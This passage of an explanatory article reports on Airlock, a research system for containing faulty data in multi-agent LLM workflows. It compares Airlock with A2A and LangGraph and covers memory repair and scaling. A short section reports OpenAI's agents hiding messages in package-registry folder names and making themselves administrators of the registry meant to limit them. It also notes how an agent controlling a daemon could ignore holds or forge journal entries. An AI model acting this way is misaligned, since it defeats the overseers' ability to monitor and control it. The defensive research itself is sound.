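| Airlock, minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Both Airlock methods protected the lamps without stopping the automation agent. But stopping the planner's team did just as well as full quarantine here, because the automation agent belonged to a different team. The minimum cut let the assistant keep answering, but none of its answers counted as correct because the bad schedule was already in its memory.

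When the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule, rejecting the schedule worked best, and all 45 answers were correct. Each Airlock method averaged nine correct answers because its hold arrived before the assistant read the schedule in only one run out of five.

The result also depends on how much the operator values a contaminated answer. In simulations of the early alert that gave such answers no value, the minimum cut blocked the schedule in time in all 120 runs and produced no wrong replies. When such answers counted as useful work, the minimum cut produced 13,556 wrong replies. The values the operator assigns don't affect the safety proof, but the proof covers only the actions the operator chose to protect.

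### Comparison with A2A and LangGraph

Zhan and colleagues then ran the same workflows on Airlock, on Google's A2A, a protocol through which agents assign one another tasks, and on LangGraph. A run counted as clean if no exposed task carried out a protected action after the alert. These are the results for faults in data:

| System | Response | Clean runs | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
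|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | Cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A | Block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A | Cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph | Cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph | Return to a checkpoint and rerun | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock | Full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock | Minimum cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Cancelling the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already used its output. LangGraph can also block the faulty output and resume the run, but only 6 of 18 runs were clean.

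LangGraph's rollback eventually finished all the healthy work in the median run. To do so, it reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 external actions.

Across 36 matched pairs, Airlock's minimum cut kept an average of only 2.9 percentage points more work than its full quarantine, a difference that could easily be chance. The minimum cut had a clear advantage in the ten matched pairs where every exposed task also took undeclared actions and started new tasks. It kept all of the healthy work in those pairs, while full quarantine kept 54%.

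In a larger simulation, however, the minimum cut was clean 0.91 percentage points more often than full quarantine but kept 0.76 points less work, across 1,860 pairs with spreading faults. It also needed about twice as many control messages in the main tests. Full quarantine is therefore a reasonable default for small, slow-spreading failures.

Finding the exact minimum made little difference in these small workflows. In another comparison, a simpler method that repeatedly picked the switch with the lowest cost per link was also clean in all 54 runs and again kept a median of 100% of healthy work. G-Safeguard's rule was clean in only 12 of those runs. Most of Airlock's advantage seems to come from knowing which agents had used the faulty data.

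### Tests with language models

In the framework comparison, ordinary programs with fixed plans replaced the language models, which made the runs easy to compare. The researchers also tested Airlock with language models that prepared three real meeting rooms and answered questions about the day's schedule. Five of the six set-ups each used a single model: Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5. The sixth combined an Opus planner with Qwen agents.

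The researchers corrupted one calendar booking, and in every faulty run the model that read the booking accepted it. Without containment, the Qwen agents carried out 60 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert, and the agents in four other set-ups carried out 75. With either Airlock method, the agents carried out none in any set-up.

When the corrupted booking reached the planner, full quarantine left all six user questions unanswered. With the minimum cut, the assistant answered five correctly in each run, and only the question about the room with the false booking was affected. The outcome was better than in the smart-home service because the corruption affected one fact instead of the assistant's whole memory.

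The researchers also compared the journals with Home Assistant's independent record of the devices. All 1,870 changes in lamp state across 161 runs matched a journal entry, and none of the 704 commands the system held switched a lamp. But the alert in these tests still identified the point where the fault had entered.

### When the alert reports only a symptom

Airlock's own detectors flag tasks that exceed their permissions or resource limits. They caught 35 of 36 such faults, usually in about 0.2 seconds. A wrong carton size doesn't exceed either, so the retailer probably wouldn't know anything was wrong until it saw the order for 40,000 kettles.

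When the controller has only a symptom, it follows the provenance graph backward and lists everything that could have influenced that symptom. Airlock then ranks these candidates by evidence. In April, *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had named this kind of ranking as a natural next step. With a single bad output and no good ones to compare it with, every candidate on the path has the same evidence score, so the ranking depends only on distance from the symptom.

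In simulations, the true origin ranked first in 37% of cases and in the top three in 97%. On the physical test system, it ranked second in all 36 runs because the task that showed the symptom always ranked first.

The researchers started containment from only the first candidate, which was the wrong place every time. Even so, 27 of the 36 runs were clean. In three of the four workflows, all the remaining harm would have come from the task with the symptom or from tasks that used its output. In the fourth, a faulty plan at the top had fed several branches. Containing one branch left the others running, and all nine runs of that workflow failed.

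Missing the true origin doesn't always lead to harm, but it removes the guarantee. Airlock can correctly confirm that it has cut off everything on its list while a branch that isn't on the list continues. The confirmation wouldn't reveal this, because the controller checks the cut against the starting points it was given.

Starting from several candidates is safer than starting from one. The proof requires only that *X*₀ contain the true origins, so it still holds if *X*₀ also contains wrong suspects. Adding a suspect can only enlarge the exposed set, which may stop more healthy work but can't weaken the protection. If the simulated ranking held up in practice, the top three candidates would include the true origin in 97 of 100 incidents, while the top candidate alone would be right in 37. The 36 physical runs didn't test this, since each started from a single candidate.

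Starting from the three nearest candidates may not be enough for the retailer. E comes first because it placed the order. C's plan and an older note that E also read from the shared memory are one step back. The bad cache entry written by A, the web-reading agent, is two steps back. The retailer would contain E, C's plan and whatever used the old note, but the wrong carton size would stay in the cache, and B, which writes the product pages, could keep publishing it.

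Starting from all four would cover every agent except payroll, the same cautious list the retailer could have drawn up without Airlock. But with the minimum cut, the retailer wouldn't have to pause them all. It could withdraw their permission to place orders, publish pages and email suppliers, and let them continue other work while someone checks the carton size.

Good outputs can help shorten the list. If D used the old note in several emails that were correct, the note is less likely to be the origin. The April paper also suggests testing candidates by replaying or removing them. The retailer could correct the carton size in a simulated rerun and see whether the order returns to normal, although this test can mislead when either of two faults alone would cause the failure.

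Real failures may start further from their symptoms than the ones in Airlock's physical tests did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the origin and the symptom. Recorded steps don't correspond exactly to links in Airlock's graph, but if an origin were five links back and each item had drawn on two earlier ones, up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 candidates would be nearer to the symptom than the origin.

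In 34 of those runs, a second, independent fault contributed to the failure, so tracing it to a single origin would have missed one of the faults. The counts are uncertain because Claude did the labelling and no human checked the labels for consistency. Still, they suggest that an operator who finds one plausible origin should not be quick to rule out the remaining candidates.

A longer list also can't include a cause that the graph doesn't contain, such as a weakness in a model that several agents share. The operator would have to treat the model as a suspect and add every agent that uses it to *X*₀.

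### Unrecorded exchanges and agents that evade the system

Airlock can't trace an exchange that doesn't pass through its daemons. OpenAI's agents passed messages through folder names in a package registry. Airlock could trace such messages only if every write to the registry and every later read of its folder list went through a daemon. Recording only package downloads would miss the messages.

Recording everything can instead make the exposed set too large. In a live trial with three coding agents revising a document, an outdated copy led to three faulty messages. Airlock marked 11 of the 22 messages on the agents' shared board as exposed, because it recorded which agents had seen the outdated text but had no way to determine which ones the text had influenced. When an agent opened an exposed document to repair it, the repaired version counted as exposed too. A person would need a way to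 declare the repair safe.

Zhan and colleagues also assume that agents don't adaptively try to evade the system, and that the daemons and coordinator are trustworthy. OpenAI's agents made themselves administrators of the registry that was supposed to limit them. An agent that gained similar control of a site daemon could ignore holds or write false journal entries, and the proof would no longer apply.

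### Contaminated memory needs separate repair

Airlock can stop an assistant from acting on a bad memory, but it doesn't repair the memory. Few systems do. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback.

Deleting the original entry isn't enough if the agent has already used it in summaries or other notes. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing memory systems after a source had been deleted, corrected or replaced. They still left 69.8–94.3% of the affected entries available.

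MemoRepair first withdraws every entry derived from the bad one, then uses a minimum cut to choose which are worth rebuilding. An entry can return only if the repaired entries it depends on return too. With complete records, none of the invalid entries stayed in use. But only 5–45% of the repair candidates came back, so an agent may lose much of what it learned.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tries to save more. It keeps a conclusion if the agent also had a trusted source for it, and reruns only the steps that affect the answer. It recovered the correct answer in 85.3% of 150 test cases, compared with 77.3% when a language model judged what to repair. However, the error came back in 26.6% of cases when the agent used the repaired memory again, compared with 12.1% for the other method.

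Both repair methods require someone to identify the faulty memory first, and missing records are a problem for both. *MemTX* (2026), a third repair system, can't repair a summary if nobody recorded that it came from the bad entry. The retailer could therefore use a list of suspects to block harmful orders, but it would need better evidence to decide which memories to delete.

### What happens with more sites

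Airlock worked well with about ten agents on three computers. Zhan and colleagues also tried a workflow of 63 agents, spread over 16, 32 or 63 sites that they simulated on two computers. Only one of the 22 runs was clean, and it was one of the six at 16 sites.

The controller usually reached its first decision about what to cut in under half a second, and sites confirmed its commands in about 40 milliseconds. The bottleneck was the single program that had to read all the journals. At 63 sites it fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, so agents carried out faulty actions before the records that would have exposed them arrived.

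The system did handle uncertainty safely. It never reported that it had contained a failure, and it released no holds during the runs. It also kept an average of 89–98% of the healthy work. An operator would at least have known that the result was indeterminate and could have stopped everything.

Keeping the journals also slows each hand-off between agents, which took 165–836 milliseconds, compared with 7–50 for A2A. Total running times stayed within 8.5% of A2A's because the agents spent most of their time on other work, but the delay would affect agents that exchange many short messages more.

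The researchers suggest dividing the journals among several coordinators. That should reduce the delay, but the coordinators would then have to agree on when they had read enough of every journal to release a hold. About 1,200 agents used OpenAI's message board, far more than AIRLOCK has handled so far.
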